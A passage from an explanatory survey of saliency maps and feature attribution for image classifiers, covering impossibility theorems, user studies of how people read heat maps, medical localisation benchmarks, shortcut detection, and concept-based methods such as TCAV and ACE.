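Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a hypothesis test. Suppose the user wants to know whether slightly more grass would raise or lower the "dog" score. The user looks at the attributions and answers "raise" or "lower" by any rule, which may include tossing a coin. The rule's sensitivity is its lowest chance of answering "lower" among all models where "lower" is correct, and its specificity is the equivalent for "raise".

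A perfect rule has a sensitivity and specificity of 1, which add up to 2. Someone who ignores the map and answers "lower" 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7, which add up to 1. The theorem states that no rule based on complete and linear attributions can guarantee a larger sum:

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

The proof uses two models with the same attributions but opposite behaviour, such as the first and third grass terms. Because the rule's input is the same for both models, it outputs "lower" with the same probability p. That output is correct for one model, so the sensitivity is at most p, and wrong for the other, so the specificity is at most 1 − p.

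Both quantities describe the worst case in the model class. The theorem therefore implies that integrated gradients offer no guarantee to a user who knows nothing else about the network, though the method could still be reliable for most networks. The same argument applies to recourse, where someone wants to know which change would improve an outcome, and to spurious features, where someone wants to know whether the model responds to a feature it should ignore.

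### Trained networks and direct queries

The pairs of functions constructed for the proof might not resemble networks trained on real data, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments with trained networks. SHAP and integrated gradients often did little better than guessing there too.

Their positive result is that a user with a specific question can often answer it by running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. One extra run with 10% of the grass hidden distinguishes the three grass terms. More complicated models need more runs. If the behaviour the user is asking about occurs in 1% of the nearby images, the probability that none of 300 random ones will show it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If it occurs in only 0.1% of them, it takes about 3,000 images to reduce that probability to 5%.

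Testing takes even more computation when many pixels can change together, because 10 pixels that can each be hidden or visible already give 1,024 combinations. The user also has to decide which changes count as nearby and what effect would matter. Bilodeau and colleagues consider having to decide an advantage, because a map lets people put off deciding and then read the result as an answer to whatever they had in mind.

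### Methods outside the theorem

Plain gradients don't satisfy completeness, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, and they distinguish the three grass terms with slopes of 2, 0 and −2. Occlusion and LIME aren't complete in general either, so the theorem doesn't generally cover them, but they still don't distinguish the terms. Both compare images in which the grass is either fully visible or fully hidden, and the three models give the same output for each of these images.

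*VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) adds small random noise to the input and measures the variance of the output. It then uses the Shapley formula to divide a change in this variance, rather than the score, among the features. A feature's attribution is the average change in variance when the feature is held at its actual value, and the attributions add up to the total change. For a linear model, the attribution of a feature with weight w is −w² times the variance of the noise.

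The table applies these methods to the grass terms. VARSHAP values appear without the minus sign, for small noise with variance v.

| Grass term | Slope | Integrated gradients, SHAP | Occlusion, LIME | VARSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 · grass | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4v |
| 2 · (2 · grass − grass²) | 0 | 2 | 2 | Almost 0 |
| 2 · (3 · grass − 2 · grass²) | −2 | 2 | 2 | About 4v |

VARSHAP can show that slight changes to a feature have almost no effect, but squaring removes the direction of any effect, so the method would not help someone decide whether to show more grass or less.

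VARSHAP's local noise does remove another weakness of SHAP. Gajewski and colleagues illustrate this with two datasets of invented patients, each divided into three groups. All three groups follow the formula Y = X₁ + 0.2 · X₂ in the first dataset, but group C follows a different formula in the second. SHAP replaces missing values with values from the whole dataset, so the change in group C can alter the explanation for a patient in group A, even though the model treats that patient exactly as before. VARSHAP avoids this because it considers only inputs close to the patient's own.

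### How simple a model has to be

If a user knows that a model is linear, the theorem's premise about the model class does not hold, and attributions become useful again. An attribution of 2 for a feature that rose from 0 to 1 then means that the slope is 2 everywhere. Even the model in the worked example is too complicated for this inference, since the ears and muzzle have attributions of 3 but slopes of 0.

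*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) starts from the set of all models that the user considers possible and that give the observed prediction. An explanation narrows this set, and the paper calls it informative if it also rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs. Ruling out models isn't enough if the remaining ones can still produce every pattern that the original set could.

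By this standard, the user learns nothing from even the gradient if the model could be any differentiable function. For any finite set of other inputs, someone could give the function any slope at the explained input by altering it only in a tiny area around that input, leaving the other predictions unchanged. Limiting how quickly the slope can change prevents this, but limiting only its size does not.

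Suppose the slope at the image is 2 and can change by at most β for each unit of movement. After a step of size t, the score changes by 2t, give or take β · t²/2. For a step of 0.1 with β = 10, the change is between 0.15 and 0.25. With β = 100, it is between −0.3 and 0.7, so the user can't tell whether the score will rise.

Networks with ReLUs don't strictly meet this condition, because their slopes can jump. But Günther and colleagues show that stable slopes around the particular input are enough. In the worked model, the ears and muzzle keep their slopes of 0 until more than half of the head is hidden. A user can rely on the gradient map for smaller changes only if they know this, and they can't learn it from the map alone.

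SHAP is similarly uninformative for decision trees when their depth is unrestricted, but informative when it is bounded. The negative result holds even for models that add up separate functions of their input features, where SHAP recovers each function's contribution exactly. An exact contribution at one input need not restrict what the model predicts at others.

Günther and colleagues prove these results for tabular data and leave the implications for images to future work. They do note that the theory fits the observation that image classifiers trained to be robust often have more readable gradient maps than ordinary ones.

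### Whether the theorem affects the ranking of regions

A region filter is used to find which parts of the image contributed to a prediction, not to predict the effect of slight changes. The three grass terms do not cause a problem for this use, because the grass adds two points to the score in each model and hiding it completely removes them. The proof by Bilodeau and colleagues does not show that attributions are wrong when read as shares of the score.

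However, attributions can fail to answer questions about whole regions, because models that behave differently can have equal attributions. The additive model 3 · ears + 3 · muzzle + 2 · grass has the same LIME weights, integrated gradients and Shapley values as the worked model, but hiding the ears lowers the score only in the additive model. By the same reasoning as before, if both models are possible, no rule based on the attributions can guarantee better results than guessing whether the ears are needed. A filter that keeps the whole head preserves six points in either model, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the prediction depends on the ears.

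*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features tend to occur together, no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. "Complete" here means that the ranking puts every pair of features in order, with no ties, and not that the attributions add up to the score.

Suppose every training photograph shows both a dog's ears and its muzzle, or neither. One training run could produce the term 6 · ears and another 6 · muzzle, with the same accuracy. A faithful ranking puts the ears first for the first network and the muzzle first for the second. A stable ranking must use the same order for both networks, and a complete ranking can't leave the two features tied, so no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. The general proof is four lines long, and the proof assistant Lean has verified it.

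This result concerns a whole family of equally good networks, so a map can still rank the regions correctly for one particular network. But the result is a reason not to treat that ranking as a claim about the task, such as "the ears matter more than the muzzle for recognising dogs".

### Useful advice can't always change smoothly

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that if a map is meant to help people change an outcome, it is sometimes unavoidable that two nearly identical photographs have very different maps. Such a difference therefore does not by itself show that the method is faulty.

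Suppose a user can change an input by at most a distance δ and wants the model's output to improve by at least τ. An attribution method is recourse sensitive if, whenever some change within that distance achieves this improvement, its attributions point towards one that does. This requirement is lenient, since any successful direction will do and the size of the attributions doesn't matter. A method is robust if its attributions are continuous, meaning they change gradually with the input. For any reasonable measure of improvement based on the model's outputs, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and robust.

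One input is enough to show the conflict. Suppose the output is x², and the user can move x by up to 1 and wants to raise the output by at least 0.5.

| Starting point | Moves that succeed | Attribution must be |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.25 | Left only | Negative |
| From −0.25 to 0.25 | Left or right | Negative or positive, but not 0 |
| Above 0.25 | Right only | Positive |

A continuous attribution that is negative on the left and positive on the right must be 0 somewhere in between, and there it indicates no direction, even though either direction would work. SmoothGrad's attribution for this function is 2x, so it fails exactly at x = 0. A method that switched abruptly from −1 to 1 would always indicate a direction that works, but it would indicate opposite directions to two users on either side of the switch.

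Fokkema and colleagues also give an image example, inspired by van Erven's failed attempts to upload a photograph for a Dutch railway card. Their model squares the difference between the average brightness of the person and that of the background, and accepts the picture if the result is above a threshold, which corresponds to a difference of about 77 brightness levels. For one rejected picture, gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP all produced flat maps, although darkening the background would have made the picture acceptable. When the person and background were its two superpixels, LIME gave every pixel the same large positive value. A user who followed this map would brighten the whole picture, which would leave the contrast unchanged.

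Integrated gradients isn't guaranteed to give a direction for change, so it is a little unfair to fault it for not giving one. But people do use attributions to find one, and the theorem shows that no new method can make this both reliable and smooth for every model.

Fokkema and colleagues discuss several ways around the conflict:

- Users who need recourse can give it priority and accept some jumps. In simple classification problems, the points where the advice jumps take up no area, but many users may still be close to one.
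- The model can be simple enough to avoid the conflict. If the set of accepted inputs is convex, pointing to the nearest accepted input is both recourse sensitive and continuous.
- The explanation can use more abstract features. "Increase the contrast" is good advice for either kind of rejected photograph, whether the background is slightly too light or slightly too dark.
- The explanation can list several options instead of one. At x = 0 it would include both left and right, and the list could change gradually even where a single recommendation can't.

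Listing several options has a parallel in the structured attention graphs that show more than one sufficient region.

### Eight methods as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight attribution methods all approximate a model by a linear one, g(x) = w · x, and use the weights w as the explanation. The methods disagree because they compare the two models on different sets of altered images, called neighbourhoods, and because some match the models' outputs and others match their slopes.

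| Method | Neighbourhood | Quantity matched |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Copies with vanishingly little noise | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Copies with random noise | Slopes |
| C-LIME | Copies with random noise | Outputs |
| Gradient times input | Copies dimmed very slightly | Slopes |
| Integrated gradients | Copies dimmed by any amount, down to black | Slopes |
| LIME | Copies with regions hidden, mostly close to the original | Outputs |
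| Kernel SHAP | Copies with regions hidden, weighted by the Shapley formula | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Copies with one region hidden | Outputs |

C-LIME is a version of LIME that adds noise instead of hiding regions. Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, deconvolution and DeepLIFT don't fit this scheme.

Han and colleagues then prove what they call a no free lunch theorem. Let d be the largest error of the best possible linear approximation over all inputs:

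d = min over linear models g of [max over inputs x of error(g, x)]

No matter how well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least d. Otherwise its error would be below d everywhere, which is impossible because d is the largest error of the best approximation.

In the worked model, d is 1.5 points if the linear model may include a constant, and the equally weighted LIME fit achieves this. The gradient at the full photograph gives the approximation 6 + 2 · grass, which is exact as long as the ears and muzzle add up to at least 1. When the whole head is hidden, however, it predicts 8 instead of the true score of 2. Which approximation is better depends on whether the user wants to predict the effect of slight changes or of removing whole regions. If the model is linear, d is 0 and one explanation can fit everywhere.

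They tested this on networks that predict life expectancy from 20 features of a country, such as health and economic data. For 100 test cases, they altered the features that each method ranked as least important and recorded how much the prediction changed. If the ranking is good, the change should be small. When they set the features to zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added random noise instead, plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best. Which methods did best depended largely on the choice of test, as it did with the saliency metrics that disagreed on the worked model.

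To choose among methods, Han and colleagues suggest checking whether a method recovers the weights of a model that is linear. For continuous inputs, this favours gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME, because the other five methods, unless modified, return each weight multiplied by its input. The check therefore favours one meaning of importance over another, since that product is the right answer for a user who wants to know how much each input contributed to the output. In the investment example, x₁ contributed 105,000 dollars, while its weight is only 1.05.

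Their other recommendation, to choose the neighbourhood according to the purpose, doesn't have this problem. Sarpong and Commey also recommend that researchers report such choices, and propose a ten-item checklist for this. For a region filter, the relevant neighbourhood consists of images with one or more whole regions hidden or kept. A gradient map describes different images, and an occlusion map covers only those with a single region missing.

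## What people conclude from highlighted regions

Most readers interpret a saliency map as they would a picture, by recognising things in the highlighted regions. For example, someone who sees a bright patch over a bird's beak may conclude that the network identified the bird by its beak. The map shows only that something in the patch mattered. The network may have responded to the beak's yellow colour, smooth texture, hooked outline or position in the image.

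Two versions of the worked model illustrate the gap. One network counts the ears as present if it finds a pointed outline, the other if it finds brown fur. With the muzzle hidden and the grass visible, the scores are:

| What happens to the ears | Network that detects pointed outlines | Network that detects brown fur |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 8 |
| Someone hides them | 2 | 2 |
| Someone colours them grey | 8 | 2 |
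| Someone rounds them off | 2 | 8 |

The two networks differ only in the last two rows, but methods that hide regions use only the first two, so they produce the same map for both.

People tend to interpret highlighted regions according to how they recognise things themselves, and to accept a map that fits, which *AttributionLab* (2023) calls confirmation bias. Many readers also treat a sensible-looking map as a sign that the prediction is right.

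### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested what people conclude from visual explanations in 19 studies with 50 participants each. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. They didn't see the class names, so they couldn't rely on what they knew about the animals or objects. With Grad-CAM maps of bird photographs, participants believed 72% of the correct predictions and 67% of the wrong ones. On ImageNet, the figures were 71% and 55%.

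A gap of five points has little practical use. If a network is wrong on 20% of bird photographs and a user accepts predictions at these rates, 19% of the accepted predictions will still be wrong.

In a harder task, participants saw four Grad-CAM maps of the same photograph, one for each of four possible classes. They had to pick the map for the correct class and, separately, the map for the class the network had predicted. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

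| Participants had to find | Birds, network right | Birds, network wrong | ImageNet, network right | ImageNet, network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct class | 71% | 26% | 51% | 30% |
| The network's choice | 69% | 54% | 48% | 36% |

When the network misidentified a bird, participants picked out its predicted class about half the time, but they identified the correct class no more often than chance. The maps therefore gave some information about which class the network had predicted, but hardly any about whether that prediction was wrong.

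The same problem arises in hospitals. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on chest X-rays from one American hospital and tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. They measured how much each saliency map concentrated on the chest, as a stand-in for plausibility, and checked whether this measure separated correct warnings from false alarms. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Grad-CAM maps of the convolutional network scored 0.48 at the original hospital, 0.49 at Stanford and 0.62 in Hanoi. The network's own confidence scored between 0.61 and 0.69. A confident false alarm comes from strong apparent evidence of disease, which lies in the chest just as evidence of real disease does.

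Chapagai and colleagues did not test how doctors read the maps, but they cite a randomised study of clinicians in which explanations did not offset the harm done by a systematically biased model.

### Maps as help with a decision

People may still decide better with a map than without one. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay people to accept or reject a network's label for a photograph. Everyone saw the label and the network's confidence. Some also saw a heat map, and others saw the three most similar training images from the predicted class. One of the heat maps was a control, made by a program that finds the most conspicuous object in a picture without using the classifier.

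On ordinary ImageNet photographs, an automatic rule that accepted labels above a fixed confidence was right 81% of the time. People who saw only the confidence reached 85%, and those who also saw a heat map reached roughly 87% to 89%. But the control heat map produced a gain in the same range, so the benefit may come from drawing attention to the object rather than from anything the map reveals about the network.

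Nguyen and colleagues also used a harder mixture with equal numbers of correctly classified, misclassified and deliberately manipulated photographs. People scored 72.4% on this mixture with the confidence alone, 72.6% with Grad-CAM, 72.1% with the control and 76.1% with similar training images.

The maps did not help with dog breeds, which few lay people know well. On ordinary dog photographs, the automatic rule was right 81% of the time. People did worse, whether they saw the confidence alone or any of the heat maps. The maps often highlighted a large part of the dog's body without pinpointing a feature that distinguishes breeds.

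### Predicting what a network will do

A person who understands a network should be able to predict its answers on new images. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) describes a test based on this idea, with 1,150 participants. In each of three rounds, a participant studied five images with the network's answers and, in most groups, a saliency map for each. The participant then predicted the network's answers for seven new images without maps. Hiding the maps kept participants from reading the answers off them.

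The table gives each group's accuracy divided by that of a group that never saw maps, combined over the three rounds. Bold marks a statistically significant improvement. The control group saw a map of visually conspicuous regions, which does not depend on the network.

| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves of two plant families | Two species of fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
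| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The first column is the best evidence for saliency maps. The network had learned to rely on the background, as in the husky experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, and the maps helped people discover this. By the last round, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted 84% of the network's answers, compared with 63% for people without maps. The control shows that the improvement didn't come merely from having something extra to look at.

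Maps still helped with the leaves, which were harder because non-experts could not sort them by shape. No map helped with the foxes, half of which the network had misclassified. The best method also varied by task. Plain gradients were of little use for the huskies but tied for first place on the leaves.

### Whether metrics predict usefulness

Automatic metrics predict these results poorly, so they cannot replace user studies. Colin and colleagues found only a weak relationship between the deletion score and usefulness, and if anything, better scores went with lower usefulness. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, the correlation between localisation and people's accuracy never exceeded 0.22, and the *HIVE* studies by Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between localisation and people's confidence in a prediction.

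Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, compared more metrics with 166 graduates in information technology. Each participant saw maps from only one method, three at a time for each of 12 ImageNet classes. After each set, they estimated how accurate the network was on that class and predicted which of six further images it would classify correctly.

Guided backpropagation had the best values on four of seven metrics, including deletion and localisation, even though its maps hardly change when the network's last layers are random. Grad-CAM was more useful to people. Their estimates of the network's accuracy were off by an average of 18 percentage points with Grad-CAM, 20 with guided backpropagation and 21 with LIME.

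Kares and colleagues also checked whether estimates were better for classes with better metric values. Better deletion scores went with better estimates for guided backpropagation and LIME, but better insertion scores went with worse estimates for LIME. With only 12 classes, one or two unusual ones could produce these patterns. The study had no group without maps, so it ranks the methods but can't show that any of them helped.

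Participants performed differently with the three methods but reported similar trust and satisfaction, so questionnaires can miss differences in usefulness. Such ratings measure plausibility. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), for example, 65 graduate students rated whether a map gave them enough information to understand a decision and made them trust it.

### Radiologists' outlines

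Medical images allow a stricter comparison, because specialists can mark where a disease is visible. In one benchmark, two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays from Stanford, and three others marked the same findings independently to show how well people agree. All seven saliency methods tested, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion, located the findings less well overall than the second group of radiologists. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, but the highest point of its maps fell inside the outlined area 29% less often than the points chosen by the second group. It did worst on findings that were small or had complicated shapes.

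Chapagai and colleagues used the same outlines with their own networks. The highest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the outline for 58% of findings with the convolutional network and 38% with the vision transformer, compared with 89% for radiologists.

These results concern localisation, not fidelity. As with the brain tumours, a miss may come from a poor map or from a network that uses other evidence, and it is hard to tell which. For example, the network in the benchmark detected support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, almost perfectly, yet the highest point of the map landed on them only 36% of the time.

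A map that highlights the correct region is ambiguous evidence too, because many findings always appear in about the same place. In *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, Qiu (2026) turned maps into boxes, then moved each box elsewhere, for instance to the centre of the image, without changing its size. On the Stanford X-rays, the boxes from class activation mapping and Grad-CAM beat the best of these displaced boxes for only two of eight findings. In a second dataset, a box in a fixed position was enough to locate every enlarged heart by a lenient standard, so even a high score may reflect where hearts usually are.

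### Shortcuts that people do and don't suspect

Saliency maps are more promising for finding shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with the task. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) demonstrates this with a network trained on data where the images of one class have a small marker added to one corner. The network is 98% accurate on test images with the marker and 63% accurate without it. On marked images, the highest point of the map falls in that corner 96% of the time for gradient maps and 100% of the time for Grad-CAM maps. The textbook warns that this helps "only if you know to check".

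In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the training images for one class, then confirmed that adding the cue to other images usually switched the network's prediction to that class.

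Each map received a score for its similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the planted cue. For the tag on hand X-rays, gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients scored 0.65 to 0.67, and guided backpropagation scored 0.81. The maps therefore did show a visible cue, but maps of a healthy network that did not use the tag also scored between 0.46 and 0.61. For the dog photographs, gradient maps of the healthy network scored higher than those of the biased one, 0.76 against 0.71. A bright tag is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, which has no outline for a reader to notice.

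In a study by Adebayo and colleagues, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. Without explanations, the median rating for a biased classifier was 4. With SmoothGrad maps it was 3, whether or not the researchers had warned participants about possible shortcuts. The maps made people more cautious but didn't lead them to reject the classifier. Only the group that received both the warning and TCAV scores rejected it, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how strongly a concept chosen in advance influences a class.

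*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanation methods may reveal unknown shortcuts. It compares the explanations of networks with and without the shortcut. An engineer with only one network who doesn't know whether it is biased can't make that comparison directly.

Saliency maps are thus more useful for checking a suspicion than for raising one. Someone who suspects that a network relies on the hospital tag can look at maps for images that contain it, compare them with maps from a network trained without tags, and then cover the tag to see whether the prediction changes. Without that suspicion, they may look only at images that lack the tag, whose maps cannot reveal the problem.

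### Where a model looks and what it sees there

Colin and colleagues suggest that saliency maps helped with huskies but not with foxes because a map shows which regions matter, but not what the network responds to in them. For the huskies and wolves, knowing the region is almost enough, because a highlighted background is either snow or grass. Both species of fox have ears and a muzzle in the same places, so a map that highlights the ears doesn't show whether their width, shape or colour determined the prediction.

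They tested this by measuring how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes look. The more similar the regions were, the less the maps helped, and the regions for the foxes were highly similar with every method. The correlation was strong, but it is based on three tasks that also differ in other ways, such as the network used and how much participants already knew about the subject.

How useful a highlighted region is also depends on the question the reader has in mind. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" and from the broader "Why dog?". The ears may be a good answer to "Why dog?" but useless for "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" if both breeds' ears matter to the network.

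A map can highlight the right place and still puzzle its reader. In 92% of images without the marker, the highest point of the Grad-CAM map for the textbook's biased network still fell in the corner where the marker usually appeared. A reader would see a bright patch over ordinary background, with no hint that the network had learned to detect a marker there.

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar case in which a network labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon "shovel". An ordinary heat map did not explain the mistake. The CRAFT method instead finds patterns that recur in the network's activations across many images and shows examples of each. The two most influential patterns in this photograph resembled dirt and ski trousers, which people often wear when they shovel snow. A viewer who saw only that the astronaut's legs were highlighted would be unlikely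 to make this connection. In the prediction test by Colin and colleagues, such explanations were significantly more useful than saliency maps in two of the three tasks. However, a person still has to interpret the example images to arrive at names like "dirt" and "ski trousers", so these names can be wrong in the same way as in the beak example.

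## Using a saliency map to choose which concepts to explain

Most photographs contain far more nameable things than a classifier uses for any one prediction. A region filter therefore uses attributions to select regions of the image or channels of the network, usually before a person or a program names them.

### Naming concepts without a filter

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, which treats every segment of an image as a candidate concept. ACE takes about 50 photographs of one class and divides each three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture textures, parts and whole objects. This gives 145 segments per photograph, or about 7,250 for the class. ACE enlarges each segment, runs it through the network and groups segments with similar activations. It scores the importance of each group only after this grouping.

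For police vans, the lettering "Police" was important and the asphalt was not, though asphalt appears in almost every picture of a van. For basketball, the players' jerseys mattered more than the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues checked 50 training photographs of basketball and found a jersey in 48.

ACE explains a class rather than a single prediction, so if only one photograph of a police van shows grass, ACE discards the grass as unrelated to the class. That makes sense for a summary of the class, but the grass may have determined the prediction for that photograph.

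Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, describe images with the help of CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP turns both pictures and texts into vectors, and a picture's vector lies close to those of texts that describe it. An ordinary classifier has its own vector f(x) for each image x, which means nothing to CLIP. Moayeri and colleagues therefore fit a linear conversion on ImageNet photographs:

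minimise over W and b: average of |W · f(x) + b − CLIP(x)|²

The texts closest to the converted vector then describe the photograph. But Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, applied the method to a photograph that a network had classified as a cat, and it produced "cushions". For another photograph, its explanation for "person" was "sedan shape".

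The cushions were in the picture, and the network's vector contained information about them. But the method never uses the class score, so it would give the same words whichever class the user asked about. Moayeri and colleagues designed it mainly for other tasks, such as searching a collection for "red food" or comparing two datasets, where the user wants a description of the whole image.

### Concept activation vectors and TCAV

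Several forms of the filter need a way to find a chosen concept inside a network. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, represent a concept as a direction among the activations of one layer, called a concept activation vector. To find the vector for "striped":

1. Collect pictures of striped things, as few as 30 in some cases, and a set of random pictures.
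2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations of the chosen layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations.
4. Take the vector v that is perpendicular to the boundary and points towards the striped examples, and scale it to length 1.

The conceptual sensitivity of a class score is its slope in this direction:

sensitivity(x) = (slopes of the score with respect to the layer's activations) · v

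With only two channels, slopes of 2 and −1 and a vector of (0.8, 0.6) give a sensitivity of 1.6 − 0.6 = 1. A small step towards "striped" would therefore raise the score. TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, counts how often this happens within a class:

TCAV score = (images of the class with positive sensitivity) / (all images of the class)

If the sensitivity is positive for 84 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score for "striped" is 0.84. The score does not depend on the size of the effect, so a concept with a small positive effect on every photograph can score higher than one with a large positive effect on most of them.

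Any two sets of pictures produce some vector, even if both sets are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores consistently differ from 0.5. This check removed a misleading result in which "dotted" had scored highly for zebras.

They also tested TCAV on networks where they could check whether the picture or a caption mattered more. They wrote captions such as "cab" on photographs of cabs, cucumbers and zebras, trained networks on these photographs, and then removed the captions to see how far accuracy fell. The TCAV scores closely matched the results. Fifty people tried to judge from saliency maps instead whether the picture or the caption mattered more. They were right only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

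With TCAV, the user names the concept first, so there is no highlighted area to interpret. But TCAV misses any concept that nobody thinks to test. Saturation also affects it, because its sensitivity is a slope. Suppose the vectors for "ears" and "grass" in the worked model point exactly along those two inputs. With everything visible, the sensitivity is 0 for ears and 2 for grass. Over a class of such photographs, the TCAV score would be 0 for ears and 1 for grass.

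TCAV and ACE remain in use. *FastCAV* (2025) replaces the classifier in step 3 with a faster calculation and reports that TCAV and ACE each give explanations similar to those they give with the classifier.

### Measuring the overlap

TCAV describes a class and LIME describes one image. Shukla, Bharati and Turk, in *CAVLI*, combine the two on the principle that a prediction depends on a concept if the regions linked to the concept are also the regions that matter to the prediction. Their method has five steps:

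1. Divide the image into superpixels and make copies with random superpixels hidden.
2. Record the class score of each copy and fit LIME's weighted sum, which gives every superpixel a weight β for the prediction.
3. Record the conceptual sensitivity of each copy and fit a second weighted sum, which gives every superpixel a weight α for the concept.
4. Calculate the correlation between the two sets of weights.
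5. Multiply it by the conceptual sensitivity of the full image.

The result is the concept dependency score:

CDS = correlation(α, β) · sensitivity(image)

Shukla and colleagues averaged this score over zebra photographs for three networks and compared it with TCAV. Bold marks each network's highest CDS.

| Concept | GoogleNet: CDS, TCAV | ResNet: CDS, TCAV | InceptionNet: CDS, TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|
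| Stripes | 0.17, 0.78 | 0.23, 0.87 | **0.45**, 0.84 |
| Grassland | **0.26**, 0.62 | **0.26**, 0.81 | 0.21, 0.71 |
| Indoor | 0.13, 0.12 | 0.11, 0.48 | −0.13, 0.43 |
| Horse | 0.02, 0.41 | 0.11, 0.51 | 0.16, 0.35 |

According to the paper's text, stripes had the highest CDS for GoogleNet and ResNet, while InceptionNet associated zebras more strongly with grassland, but the table shows the reverse for all three networks. Swapping the table's CDS values for stripes and grassland would remove the contradiction, so two columns may be mixed up, but the mistake could equally be in the text. This matters because a zebra classifier that depends more on grassland than on stripes has learned a shortcut.

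The paper also cites agreement with TCAV as evidence for the new score. But TCAV ranks stripes first for every network, so if the table is right, the two measures have different top concepts for two of the three networks.

The formula gives a positive score when the correlation and the sensitivity are both negative, as if the prediction depended on the concept. The α weights also may not show where a concept is. In the worked model, the sensitivity to grass is 2 in every copy, even when the grass is hidden, so all the α weights are 0 and the correlation is undefined. The sensitivity to ears is 6 when the whole head is hidden and 0 otherwise. The α weights for the ears, muzzle and grass are then −3, −3 and 0, and their correlation with LIME's weights of 3, 3 and 2 is −1.

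Measuring how strongly each copy activates the concept, instead of the sensitivity, would locate the ears and the grass correctly, but the correlation would still be a poor guide. If the photograph also contains clouds, the LIME weights are 3, 3, 2 and 0, which average 2. The grass's weight equals this average, so its correlation is 0, even though the grass adds two points to the score.

### Choosing the examples that define a concept

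A saliency map can also help earlier, when a classifier learns what a concept looks like. TCAV learns "dog" from whole photographs of dogs, which may include lawns and sofas. Wang, Lee and Qi, in *HINT*, use only the parts of each photograph that a saliency map marks as relevant:

1. Compute the slopes of the class score with respect to a hidden layer's activations, averaged over noisy copies as in SmoothGrad.
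2. At each location, combine the slopes of all channels into one number (the square root of the sum of their squares), and rescale the results to between 0 and 1.
3. Treat locations with a value of at least 0.5 as examples of the concept and all others as background.
4. Train a linear classifier to separate the concept's locations from the background and from the locations of other concepts.

Shapley values then estimate how much each channel contributes to this classifier. The concepts come from a dictionary-like hierarchy, in which a husky is also a canine, a mammal and an animal, so the same locations can be examples of concepts at several levels.

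Wang and colleagues applied this to VGG19, a network trained on specific labels such as "husky" but never on "mammal". The classifier for "mammal" scored only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 when it used an early layer, but 0.66 with a much later one. The network had therefore formed something like a general category without being taught it. They also found that the classifier for "bird" mistakenly responded to the wheels of a car, because birds and cars shared some channels.

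Using the filter this way makes errors in the saliency map harder to notice. In the worked model, the slopes would select only the grass, so the classifier for "dog" would learn from patches of grass and treat the dog's head as background. A user who saw only the finished classifier would have no reason to suspect that the saliency map was wrong.

### Hiding everything else

The most direct form of the filter removes the unimportant part of the picture and uses another program to describe the rest. An early version by Tursun, Denman and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Self-Explainability of Deep Neural Networks with Heatmap Captioning and Large-Language Models*, draws a box around each highlighted area, crops it and uses CLIP to choose a name for it from a fixed list. A template turns the name, position and main colours into a caption, which ChatGPT uses to write a report.

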